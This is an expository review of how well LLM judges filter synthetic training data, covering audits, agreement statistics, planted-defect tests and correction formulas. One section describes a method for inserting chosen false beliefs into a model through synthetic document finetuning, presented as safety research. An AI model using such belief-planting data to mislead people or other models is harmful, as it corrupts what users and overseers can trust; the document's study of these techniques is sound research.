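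Code can also find contradictions that a judge misses. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) audited LLM explanations of software vulnerabilities. A judge that assessed each explanation as a whole missed the problem in 86.8% of the records where mechanical checks had found an error. It praised one explanation for tracing all the relevant paths even though the explanation contradicted itself. A second LLM judge with a more structured prompt flagged too many errors at most stages, so the structured prompt alone was not a good substitute for the mechanical checks.

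The second factor is severity, which judges often get wrong. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared LLM and expert marks on 224 handwritten exam answers by high-school students. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 64 of them. In 26 of these cases, the disagreement was over how serious an error was, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that was not there. A rule that relied on its severity labels would repeat such mistakes. Two human graders never differed by two points on a sample of 50 answers, so the marking scheme was clear enough to apply. The problem may be smaller for synthetic data, since Gemini's rate of errors this large was 12.8% on solutions written by LLMs, compared with 28.7% on the students' answers.

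False findings matter more as checklists get longer. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 3% of good documents, rejecting every document that fails at least one check keeps only 74% of the good ones (0.97¹⁰).

A rule that counts findings may also reject a bad document for the wrong reason. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, two small open models reviewed answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. The models caught 62% and 76% of these answers when any finding counted, but 33% and 24% when the finding had to give the right reason. Both models also flagged many correct answers, so the higher rates partly reflect a tendency to flag answers whether or not they are wrong. Checking the reason is difficult to automate. The researchers' scoring program agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies.

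## Audits of datasets and reviews in real use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew in advance which items were bad. Developers of a working dataset don't know this, so they need people to read a sample to find out what a filter let through. Few such checks have been published, and they are small. The judges in them usually caught more than half of the bad items, and some were too strict rather than too lenient.

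### A clinician's check of medical questions

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical training set of about 534,000 questions with answers. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote roughly 340,000 of the questions and all of the answers. One clinician read 60 items from an early version and rejected ten. The clinician also marked specific problems, and two Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, checked the same items for the same problems.

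| Problem | Items the clinician marked | Gemini also marked | Gemini's kappa | Gemma also marked | Gemma's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 3 | 0.23 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 | 0.46 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 | 0.52 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Invented content | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.09 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

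κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. Gemini's kappa of 0.23 on factual errors implies that it marked 12 items, three of which the clinician also marked. The two therefore agreed on 48 of the 60 items, or 80%. Because both left most items unmarked, chance alone would produce 74% agreement, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.23. The same calculation implies that Gemma marked ten items.

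Both judges therefore missed half of the factual errors and raised two or three apparent false alarms for every error they found. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because only one clinician read the items and could have overlooked errors too. With only six errors in the sample, finding three is compatible with a true detection rate from about 12% to 88%.

The judges did much better at identifying the items that the clinician had rejected outright. They scored every item on five general criteria, including safety and clinical soundness, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues counted an item as flagged if any score was −1 or lower. Gemini flagged 9 of the 10 rejected items and 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted, while Gemma flagged 8 and 11, respectively.

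That gives Gemini a TPR of 66%, a TNR of 90% and a J of 0.56, and Gemma a TPR of 78%, a TNR of 80% and a J of 0.58. Both judges were more likely to reject a good item than to approve a bad one. Used as a filter, Gemini would have cut the share of bad items from 16.7% to 2.9%, but it would also have discarded a third of the good ones. However, a low score on any criterion was enough to reject an item, so a judge could catch a bad item without recognising what was wrong with it. This may be why the same judges looked so much weaker on factual errors.

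The developers used the audit to repair the pipeline. They regenerated truncated answers and dropped questions for which the answering model never reached the stored answer. The two judges then screened about 200 items from each of the four parts of the new version. Gemini flagged 12.2% and Gemma 9.7%, weighted by the size of each part.

It would be tempting to correct these figures with the error rates from the audit, using the formula from Lee and colleagues. For Gemini, the estimated share of good items would be

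(0.878 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.56 = 1.39

or 139%, which is impossible. Gemini had flagged 34% of the good items in the audit, but it flagged only 12.2% of all items in the new version, so its false-alarm rate must have fallen. The new items may have been easier to judge, or the audited sample may have had an unusual mix. Either way, a developer who changes the generator needs a new human sample to measure the judge again.

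The two judges also disagreed about where the remaining problems were. On the synthetic patient cases, Gemini flagged factual errors in 26% of items and Gemma in 8%. Without a clinician's labels for the new version, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the true rate.

### Test questions and programming tasks

A filter can also be imperfect at its strictest setting. *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to clean two synthetic test sets about technical manuals. The judge rated every question-and-answer pair from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and only pairs with a 10 were kept.

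Domain experts examined 100 of the original pairs and found 24 ill-formed, meaning that the question or its answer was vague, incomplete or hard to understand without the surrounding text. The filter removed 17 of these (about 71%). The other seven had received a perfect score of 10, so a higher pass mark could not have removed them. Across both test sets, 69% of all pairs got a 10.

The filter dropped 26% of one test set and 32% of the other. If the experts' sample was typical of both, the filter also removed about 16% of the well-formed pairs. That would put J at roughly 0.55, close to the medical judges, and the ill-formed share would fall from 24% to about 10%. These pairs were test questions, and unlike a faulty training example, a faulty test question distorts the measured score of every model that attempts it.

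Bhushan and colleagues also checked a newer Llama model that graded answers by comparing them with stored correct answers. It passed only 4 of the 61 answers that most experts judged wrong and rejected 9 of the 50 that most judged correct, for a J of about 0.75. The tasks and models differ, but the result fits the earlier finding that judges do better when they are given a correct answer.

Some pipelines avoid LLM verdicts by running code. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, generated programming-contest tasks together with solutions and tests. Since no trusted solution existed, they used what they call dual verification:

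1. Models wrote several candidate solutions for each task, and the pipeline ran all of them on the same generated inputs.
2. For each input, the output that most candidates produced became the "correct" one.
3. The candidate that matched these outputs best, with more weight on large inputs, became the reference solution, provided that it also did well on a held-back half of the tests.

The researchers also discarded about 37% of tasks because GPT-5 could not pass a single test on them. They then examined 150 tasks from the training set by hand. Of these, 10% were not well defined, 12.7% had a wrong reference solution, and 12.7% had wrong test outputs. Given the sample size, the true share of wrong reference solutions could be anywhere from about 8% to 19%.

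About 18 of the 19 wrong test outputs had the same cause. Some tasks asked for a function without saying how a program should read its input or print its result, and their tests ended up with an empty string as the expected output. Presumably most candidates printed nothing, so the majority vote chose an empty output. Wu and colleagues added a rule to remove such tests before they built the final training set, so the audit overstates the errors in that set. This fault, which a vote could not have caught, could be found by a one-line check for empty outputs or by a person reading a few examples.

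They had also tried the method on 500 real contest tasks with known tests. Only 85.0% of the selected solutions passed all their tests, an error rate of 15%, which is close to the 12.7% in the hand audit. The researchers report an error rate of 7.85% because the solutions passed 92.15% of the tests on average, but a solution that fails any test is wrong.

### Agreement between judges

A second model costs much less than a clinician, so developers sometimes check one LLM judge against another. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates records of an AI agent handing subtasks to other agents and deciding which tools and files each may use. GLM-5.2 wrote the tasks and judged the finished records, passing 2,871 of 4,413. GPT-6 Sol then judged a random sample of 100 using the same material and criteria, and gave the same overall verdict 91% of the time. The developers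 take this agreement as support for using LLM verification as a filter.

The comparison shows that another judge would have kept mostly the same records, but not whether those records deserved to be kept, because no human labelled them. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, exactly one is wrong, so nine disagreements in 100 records mean that their average error rate is at least 4.5%. The agreement figure doesn't rule out a much higher rate, because both judges could be wrong about any of the other 91 records.

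Two judges can easily reach high agreement when both approve almost everything. Suppose each has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, their errors are independent, and 7.5% of the documents are bad. They will agree on 90% of the documents, although each passes three quarters of the bad ones and their kappa is only 0.06.

GLM-5.2 rejected about a third of the records, so its agreement with GPT-6 Sol is more informative. If GPT-6 Sol rejected a similar share of the sample, their kappa would be about 0.80. The two judges clearly respond to something in common, which may be real faults, or cues and blind spots that both learned from similar text. Having people label a few dozen records, including some that both judges passed, would begin to distinguish these explanations.

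The programming data shows on a small scale how shared errors inflate agreement. With four solutions from one model, majority voting found the right output for 89.9% of test inputs. With two solutions each from two different models, it found 92.6%, cutting the error rate by about a quarter with the same number of votes. Doubling the mixed pool to eight solutions raised accuracy only to 92.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that mixing models reduces shared errors but cannot rule them out.

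The medical pipeline also uses agreement as a filter, with similar limits. For each multiple-choice question, gpt-oss-120b made up to eight attempts, and the pipeline dropped the question if no attempt matched the stored answer. This test is lenient, because a model that picks a wrong stored answer only one time in five will still match it within eight attempts 83% of the time. For the synthetic questions, gpt-oss-120b had also written the stored answers, so the same mistake could produce both the wrong stored answer and the match.

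The filter dropped 7.7% and 8.2% of questions in the two synthetic multiple-choice sets, and 8.4% of questions with answers from human exam writers. By this measure, the synthetic questions were no worse than the human ones. The similar rates could mean that the synthetic answers were about as reliable, but they could equally mean that the filter removed hard but correct questions from the human sets while the generator mostly repeated its own mistakes on the synthetic ones.

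### Evidence that filtering helps training

A judge that misses many faults can still improve a dataset. Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, tested this with LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. They had GPT-4o analyse LLaVA's mistakes and write new questions of the same kind. Many of these came with descriptions that another model used to generate images. GPT-4o then rated each example 1 (incorrect), 2 (partly correct) or 3 (fully correct), and they kept only those rated 3.

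The researchers trained LLaVA with different selections of this data and tested it on OK-VQA, a benchmark of image questions that require outside knowledge.

| Synthetic data added to LLaVA's usual training | OK-VQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0 |
| Only examples with the lowest rating | 57.5 |
| Unfiltered examples | 58.8 |
| Only examples with the highest rating | 63.3 or 61.5 |

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues report a score of 63.3 for the filtered data in their discussion of filtering, but 61.5 for the same run in their main results. The lower figure seems more likely, since two runs with less filtered data both scored 61.3. If it is correct, filtering added 2.7 points instead of 4.5, still more than the unfiltered data added to the baseline. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the gain was only 0.8 points, from 72.2 to 73.0.

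The most informative result is that the lowest-rated examples added almost nothing. The ratings therefore distinguished useful examples from nearly useless ones even though the same model had written and judged them, so shared errors did not make self-grading worthless here. One reason may be that many faults arose outside GPT-4o's text, when the image generator failed to draw what was described. A judge that can see the picture can catch such a failure without doubting its own text.

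The rejection rates are consistent with this. For VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, the filter removed 81% of examples with generated images and 34% of those with real ones. For InfoVQA, which uses real infographics, it removed 5%. These rates alone are not enough to tell whether the judge was right to reject so few of the infographic examples.

Three of the researchers also rated 200 examples from the dataset on the same kind of three-point scale, and correctness averaged 2.78. That average means that between 11% and 22% of the correctness ratings fell below the 3 that GPT-4o's filter required (11% if all the lower ratings were 1s, 22% if they were all 2s). The researchers were rating their own data. They also did not rate rejected examples, so the check gives no TNR.

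Training results measure whether data is useful, which can differ from whether it is correct. A filter might help because it removes wrong answers, or because it leaves clearer images or questions closer in style to the benchmark. Replacing the agent pipeline's judge with random filtering tested whether any selection would have helped, and the resulting models consistently did worse. The GLM-5.2 verdicts therefore carried some information about which records were good for training, which is better evidence for the judge than its agreement with GPT-6 Sol.

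### A fault in Anthropic's synthetic documents

Poor synthetic data can also go unnoticed when no judge has approved it. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic for giving a model a chosen belief, such as that bakers should preheat the oven to 450 degrees for a cake. An LLM generates tens of thousands of varied documents written as if the belief were true, and the target model trains on them. The method is intended for safety research, such as replacing a model's knowledge of a dangerous procedure with harmless falsehoods.

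The generator was supposed to receive a detailed description of an imaginary world in which the belief was true. It then drafted the documents, and an LLM criticised and rewrote each draft. The researchers reported in April 2025 that this rewriting greatly strengthened the inserted beliefs and, for some facts, determined whether the model adopted the belief at all.

On 20 June they added a correction. Because of a bug, the LLM that wrote the drafts had never received the description of the imaginary world. The drafts were therefore abnormally poor and sometimes contradicted the belief they were meant to support. The rewriting step had fixed these problems. With the bug fixed, rewriting still helped, but less, and the other results did not change.

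This was not a false pass by an LLM judge, because Wang and colleagues describe no step in which a judge accepted or rejected the synthetic documents. They mention filtering with model graders only for real news articles, which they collected for comparison. Models did rate the synthetic documents before and after rewriting, and scored the rewritten ones as more consistent with the imaginary world but less realistic. The researchers had also noticed that rewriting removed placeholders such as "[Name here]" and statements of the true fact. Both were symptoms of the bug, but the researchers explained them as ordinary flaws of first drafts.

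The case is still relevant to auditing because a before-and-after comparison correctly showed that the second version was better but obscured why the first was so bad. An audit that compared the drafts with the instructions their generator had actually received might have found the cause. A judge would also have needed the description of the imaginary world, because without it, a draft that states the true oven temperature looks like a good document about baking.

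### Faults that experts don't agree on

All of these audits use the human verdict as the standard, which works for a wrong test output but less well for general quality. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that LLMs could not reliably identify "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI writing. But expert editors barely agreed with each other on the overall label (kappas from −0.12 to 0.11).

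When kappas are this low, one editor's label is almost no help in predicting another's, though the editors may still agree on most texts. Suppose two editors each label 10 of 100 texts as slop and choose entirely different ones. They agree on 80 texts, yet their kappa is −0.11, because chance alone would give 82% agreement. A judge that fails to match the editors' labels may be bad at finding slop, or the editors may have no shared standard to match.

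Experts in other fields also agree on some judgments much more than on others. When clinicians compared pairs of answers in a separate test by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, their kappa on which answer was safer was only 0.306. An LLM judge's kappa with them was 0.311, about what another clinician would have achieved. Three experts graded a model's answers for Bhushan and colleagues, who measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for several raters. Alpha was 0.92 for answers written from retrieved passages but only 0.66 for answers written from memory, which were longer and more rambling.

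An auditor can ask narrower questions. In the slop study, the editors' overall labels correlated with more specific qualities such as relevance and coherence. "Does this paragraph answer the question?" should get more consistent answers than "Is this slop?", and it is easier to show that a judge was wrong to pass a text on the narrower question. Having two people read each item also helps, because their agreement shows how well a judge could be expected to do. The medical audit had only one reader per item, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement over factual errors came from the judges' mistakes.

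### Peer review at machine-learning conferences

Peer review provides far more data than any of these audits, and some reviewers now write their reviews with an LLM's help. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine-learning conferences. Weak papers scored much higher in LLM-aided reviews than in human ones, and the gap closed as the quality of the papers rose.

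LLM-aided reviews were especially favourable to papers written with LLM help, but such papers were more common among the weaker submissions, which can produce this pattern without any favouritism. Suppose reviewers who use an LLM score every weak paper one point higher than they otherwise would, and score strong papers the same. If 60% of LLM-aided papers are weak but only 30% of the others are, the average bonus is 0.6 points for LLM-aided papers and 0.3 for the rest. The reviewers seem to favour LLM-aided papers by 0.3 points, although they treat all weak papers alike.

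When the researchers compared papers of similar quality, they found general leniency toward weak papers and no real preference for LLM text. This is consistent with the experiments on preference leakage, in which judges favoured models trained on the judges' own outputs. Conference papers come from many models and human editors, so their text will seldom closely resemble the output of a reviewer's LLM.

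A conference could offset a uniform rise in scores with a higher threshold, but a rise that is larger for weak papers is harder to offset. Suppose human reviews average 4 for weak papers and 7 for strong ones, while LLM-aided reviews average 5 and 7. The difference between the two groups shrinks from three points to two, so no threshold will separate them as well as before unless the scores within each group also become less scattered.

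Reviews that an LLM wrote entirely on its own were even more lenient, and their ratings were so compressed that they failed to distinguish good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers who used an LLM were much less lenient, so they must have corrected or ignored some of its suggestions. A data filter normally runs without a human reviewer, so the fully automatic reviews are the closer parallel. They are also consistent with the experiment in which LLM reviewers noted integrity problems in fabricated papers but still gave them passing scores.

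The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. Reviewers choose whether to use an LLM, and those who do may be short of time or unfamiliar with the subject, which could make them lenient even without it. Researchers also usually have to infer LLM use from a review's wording, and they can be wrong. The fully automatic reviews avoid both problems because researchers generated them with an LLM themselves.

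The quality of a paper is harder to measure because no answer key exists, so researchers rely on proxies such as the other reviewers' scores or the final decision. If they use human scores, some papers will land at the bottom only because their reviewers were unusually harsh, and almost any new review would rate them higher. The reverse happens at the top. If LLM-aided reviews were also more lenient on every paper by, say, half a point, they could score weak papers well above the human reviews and strong papers about the same. Some of the apparent compression of scores in LLM-aided reviews may therefore come from how quality is measured.

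Peer review also differs from data filtering in several ways. A reviewer assesses the novelty and importance of a long argument, on which human experts often disagree, while a filter mostly looks for definite faults such as a wrong answer or a missing condition. Submitted papers come from authors with a reputation to protect, but a generator may produce hundreds of items with the same fault. A lenient review usually has less effect than a lenient filter, because a senior reviewer considers several reviews before deciding, while a document the filter approves usually goes straight into the training set.

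## How to test whether a grader is rubber-stamping

The clinician who checked 60 medical questions found only six factual errors, too few to measure how many a judge misses. A developer can get more bad documents by planting defects in good ones. A full test has six steps:

1. Start with documents that people have read and found good.
2. Plant defects in some of them, ranging from obvious to subtle.
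3. Reword others without changing what they say. These are sham edits, and they serve as a control.
4. Add anchors, which are items whose correct score the developer knows in advance.
5. Hide all of these among ordinary documents from the generator and run the judge on everything.
6. Have people label random samples of the ordinary documents without seeing the verdicts, then calculate the TPR and TNR with their uncertainty.

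Hiding the test items matters mostly for human readers, since an LLM judge that reads one document at a time can't detect an unusual mix.

The German-law pipeline could test its reviewer this way, for example on the question about what happens to possession when someone dies:

| Test item | Answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Possession passes to the heir. | Pass |
| Sham edit | The heir takes over possession. | Pass |
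| Subtle defect | Possession passes to the heir once the heir has the keys. | Reject |
| Obvious defect | Possession passes to the landlord. | Reject |
| Anchor | A correct answer about a different section | Reject |

### Planted defects and sham edits

A judge may reject a damaged document because the editing made it read oddly, without noticing the fault. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, used sham edits to rule this out. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared pairs of research proposals and could call a tie. The researchers took 20 proposals and damaged one part at a time: the link to earlier papers, the choice of measurement, or the result that would prove the idea wrong. They also made a sham edit of the same part in the same style. Their measure is

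sham-adjusted preference = P(original beats damaged version) − P(original beats sham edit)

The judge called a tie in all 120 comparisons with sham edits, so rewording alone did not sway it. It preferred the original in all 120 comparisons with obviously damaged versions, so a test with only obvious defects would have made it look perfect. With subtle defects, its sham-adjusted preference for the original fell to 0.62 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.68).

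For a judge that passes or rejects single documents, the equivalent measure is the share of damaged documents it rejects minus the share of sham-edited documents it rejects. This is Youden's J, with the sham-edited documents counted as good. A judge that rejects 70% of the damaged documents and 60% of the sham-edited ones has a J of 0.10, so most of its rejections have nothing to do with the defects.

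*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates much of this. It includes 16 kinds of harmless edit, such as changing the tone or reordering the rubric, and seven kinds of damaging edit, such as adding a factual inconsistency or removing a requirement. One language model makes most of the edits, and a second checks that each worked as intended. The tool also runs the judge several times on the unedited items, because some verdicts change at random.

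In one audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored conversations from 1 to 10. Repeating the same call changed 4.0% of its scores by more than the permitted one point, while reordering the rubric changed 15.9% by more than that. One conversation's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 after the reordering.

The researchers also had three judges decide whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. The judges were accurate on the original solutions but missed many of the planted defects:

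| Judge | Accuracy on originals | Damage detected, Qwen 3.8 Max edits | Damage detected, Kimi K3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 48.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 41.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

The judges were steady, since harmless edits changed at most 3.9% of verdicts, but they often missed edits meant to damage a solution. Some of those edits may not have made the solution wrong, because a solution in the wrong format, or without its last sentence, can still contain correct mathematics. A planted defect is a fair test only if the rubric forbids it.

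The results also depended on which model made the edits. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's detection rate was 19 points higher for damage by Kimi K3 than for damage by Qwen. Because the rate depends on the defects as well as the judge, developers should report it separately for each kind and severity of defect. Otherwise, they could raise it just by adding defects that are easier to spot.

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) tests how well deliberately damaged text can replace human ratings for ranking automatic quality metrics. Language models rewrote reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe invention (level 5). The paper ranks the metrics by how closely their scores followed the level of damage, and compares this with a ranking based on human ratings. For questions in Czech, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 to 0.96. For news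 summaries, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model and prompt that produced the damage.

These metrics compare a text with a reference, so the figures may not carry over to LLM judges. But they suggest that planted damage resembles real faults much more closely in some tasks than in others. Eigler and colleagues also warn against using the same model to create and judge the damage.

### Anchors

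Anchors, which are submissions whose correct score is known in advance, can show whether a judge uses its scale sensibly. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 German exam cases. Three LLM judges compared each opinion with an expert's reference solution, and the middle of their three scores counted. For every case, the researchers also submitted three anchors: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and a copy of the facts of the case. The matching reference solution scored 100 every time, and the other two anchors scored 0.

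The solution to a different case is a particularly useful anchor because it is expert-written, well structured and full of citations, but answers the wrong question. A judge that graded only on style would give it a high score.

Zubaer and colleagues point out, however, that these anchors cover only the easy ends of the scale. The judges had the reference solution, so they could recognise an answer to the wrong case without any legal judgment. They agreed less on real opinions, where Claude Opus 5's average score was 70, 74 or 90 depending on the judge. A judge that fails the anchors is unusable, but one that passes may still miss ordinary errors, so the test also needs subtle defects.

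### Faults in the planted defects

Planted defects can themselves be faulty. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 8 of the 20 cases needed replacement material because the first subtle defect or sham edit didn't look natural enough. Two automatic validators agreed on what an edit had damaged in only 118 of 180 checks.

Suppose a share w of the planted defects left the document perfectly good. The judge then rejects these at the same rate as other good documents, and

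measured TNR = (1 − w) × TNR + w × (1 − TPR)

A judge that rejects 90% of bad samples (its TNR) and approves 96% of good ones (its TPR) would appear to have a TNR of 73% if a fifth of the inserted defects left the samples good, and 56% if two fifths did. Defects that are too crude make the TNR look too high, because almost any judge will catch them.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how such a fault produced a convincing false result. Ballı tested whether judges could tell a faithful answer from an invented one in Turkish and English. DeepSeek wrote the invented Turkish answers, and the invented English ones came from an existing benchmark. One judge, GLM, picked the faithful answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% of the time in Turkish.

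The 32-point gap passed four checks. It appeared with 50 items and remained with 500, where the confidence interval was narrow. GLM's developers seemed to have trained it on relatively little Turkish, which could plausibly explain the gap. Finally, when Gemini wrote the invented answers instead of DeepSeek, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%, which seemed to show that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's text in particular.

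Then Ballı read some of the items. The program used the same five-token limit for judging and writing (a token is a word or part of one). That was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B", but it cut DeepSeek's answers off after about two words. Of these answers, 81% were the beginning of a polite opening such as "Of course", 12% were copies of the faithful answer, and the rest were other fragments. A different part of the program, without this limit, handled Gemini's answers. After Ballı set separate limits for judging and writing, 98.8% of DeepSeek's answers were valid and GLM's accuracy on them was 100%.

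The fault also distorted a real preference, because the short answers made DeepSeek appear biased against bullet points. As judge, DeepSeek picked the version with a bullet point at most 43% of the time when the Turkish or English answers were one or two words long, but 81% of the time when Turkish answers had at least 16 words.

Ballı explains the case using the software-testing concept of a test oracle, an easy, mechanical way to decide whether an output is correct. If a program makes a wrong answer by changing a number in a right one, another program can confirm the change by comparing the two, but there is nothing to compare with when a language model writes the wrong answer freely. To demonstrate the mechanical check, Ballı had a program change the first number in 30 Turkish sentences and deliberately leave another 20 unchanged. A simple text comparison classified all 50 correctly.

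This check confirms that the text changed, but not that the new text is wrong. Replacing "at least 10" with "at least 9" may leave a sentence true. Mechanical edits can also look unnatural, and they cover only the kinds of error somebody thought to program. To test a judge of synthetic data, they work well for planting wrong numbers, dates and names, but poorly for planting a subtle flaw in an argument.

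Simple checks would also have helped with the freely written answers. A text comparison would have found the copies, and a word count did reveal the problem. Before reading the items, Ballı had noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, but took this as a reason why GLM found the items hard and did not suspect a fault.

Ballı now recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating anything. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number of items needed for a probability C of seeing at least one is

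n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To be 99% certain of finding at least one faulty item, a person needs to read 13 items if 30% are faulty, 21 if 20% are, and 44 if 10% are. Reading 20 items will therefore expose a broken pipeline, but it may miss an occasional bad defect. It is also worth having a person read every planted defect that the judge passed, because any void defects among them count as the judge's mistakes.

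### Error rates with intervals

Planted defects measure how often the judge catches those particular defects. The ordinary documents show how often it catches the generator's own faults, but only if people label some of them. A sample of passed documents shows how many bad ones remain in the dataset. The TNR also requires a sample of rejected documents. If P is the pass rate, b the share of bad documents among the passes and r their share among the rejections, then

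TNR = (1 − P) × r ÷ [(1 − P) × r + P × b]

Suppose a judge passes 93% of a dataset. People label 200 of the passed documents and find 23 bad ones (11.5%), then label 100 of the rejected documents and find 51 bad ones. Bad documents that the judge rejected therefore make up about 3.57% of the dataset (7% × 51%), and all bad documents make up about 14.27%. Dividing the first by the second gives a TNR of 25%, and the same method gives a TPR of 96%. If the same judge had caught 90% of the planted defects, those defects were much easier to detect than the generator's real faults.

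Small samples leave these rates uncertain. For a proportion p measured on n documents, a good 95% interval is the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

A judge that catches 25 of 100 planted defects has a TNR between about 18% and 34%. If it also passes 96 of 100 good documents, its J is 0.21, with an approximate interval of 0.12 to 0.30. These results are enough to conclude that the judge is weak but is not passing documents completely at random.

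If the judge gives scores, the developer should calculate J at every possible pass mark to tell whether the judge is lenient or rubber-stamping. The developer should then check the best pass mark on fresh documents, because the highest of several uncertain J estimates is usually partly due to luck.

### Correcting the pass rate

Once the error rates are known, a developer can solve the earlier equation for the pass rate, P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR), for the share of good documents, g. Collecting the terms that contain g gives

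P = (1 − TNR) + g × (TPR + TNR − 1)

and therefore

g = (P + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. With a pass rate of 93%, a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the estimated share of good documents, g, is 0.18 ÷ 0.21, or 86%. About one document in seven is therefore bad, although the judge passed 93% of the dataset.

The estimate also breaks down for a poor judge because, in the rearranged equation, P rises with g along a straight line whose slope is J. When J is 0.21, an error of one percentage point in P becomes an error of almost five points in g. When J is zero, the pass rate is the same whether the dataset is entirely good or entirely bad. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore requires J to be nonzero for its results on this estimator.

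The uncertainty in the error rates matters as well. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate:

Var(g) = [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/n_bad + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n_good] ÷ J²

Here n is the number of documents behind the pass rate, and n_bad and n_good are the numbers of known bad and good documents used to measure the judge. Running the judge on more documents shrinks only the first term, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out. The table shows what the other two terms do in the example:

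| Uncertain rate | 95% interval | Resulting estimate of g |
|---|---|---|
| TNR, from 25 of 100 bad documents | 18–34% | 78–90% |
| TPR, from 96 of 100 good documents | 90–98% | 77% to above 100% |
| TPR, from 960 of 1,000 good documents | 95–97% | 82–92% |

The TPR matters more than the TNR here because most of the documents are good, and a small change in the TPR affects all the good ones. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten documents of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining effort. In this example, the best split is roughly 27 bad documents for every 73 good ones. A developer who mainly wants to know whether the judge catches faults needs a larger share of bad documents, since the TNR is then less certain than the TPR.

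A nearly perfect pass rate is especially easy to misread. If a judge rejects none of 1,000 documents and is known to catch 20% of bad ones, probably no more than about 1.5% of them are bad. But if nobody has measured how often the judge catches the faults that actually occur, any share of them could be bad. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns, but it reported defects per turn of conversation. A catch rate for patterns can't correct a count of turns, because some patterns may occur far more often than others. For the same reason, a TNR for whole documents should not be used to correct the share of faulty sentences.

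The correction works better when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a paper made similar points. The judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a J of 0.84, so an error of one percentage point in the raw share changes the corrected share by only 1.2 points. The study calculated uncertainty by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from the same paper are not independent. Synthetic documents written from the same seed are not independent either, so they also need to be resampled as a group.

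### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

If a judge is weak, it may be better to estimate the share of good documents from human labels alone than to correct the judge's pass rate. If people label 200 random documents and find 86% of them good, the uncertainty is about ±5 percentage points. If the developer instead uses the 200 labels to measure the weak judge's accuracy and correct its pass rate, the uncertainty is about ±15 points, even when the labels are split between good and bad documents in the best way. Planting defects makes bad documents easier to obtain, but it helps only if the planted defects are as hard for the judge to catch as the real ones.

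Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine both sources. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

estimate = good share in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on all documents − pass rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ is larger for a better judge. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so it has little effect on the estimate. For the weak judge, λ should be about 0.4. If people find 86% of the sample good, and the judge passes 92% of the sample and 93% of the whole dataset, the estimate is 86% + 0.4 × (93% − 92%) = 86.4%.

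How much the verdicts help depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

ρ² = J² × g(1 − g) ÷ [P(1 − P)]

By a formula in Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, adding an unlimited number of verdicts to n human labels is worth about as much as having n ÷ (1 − ρ²) human labels. For a dataset that is 86% good, this gives:

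| Judge | J | ρ² | Value of 200 human labels plus unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 96%, TNR 25% | 0.21 | 0.08 | About 218 labels |
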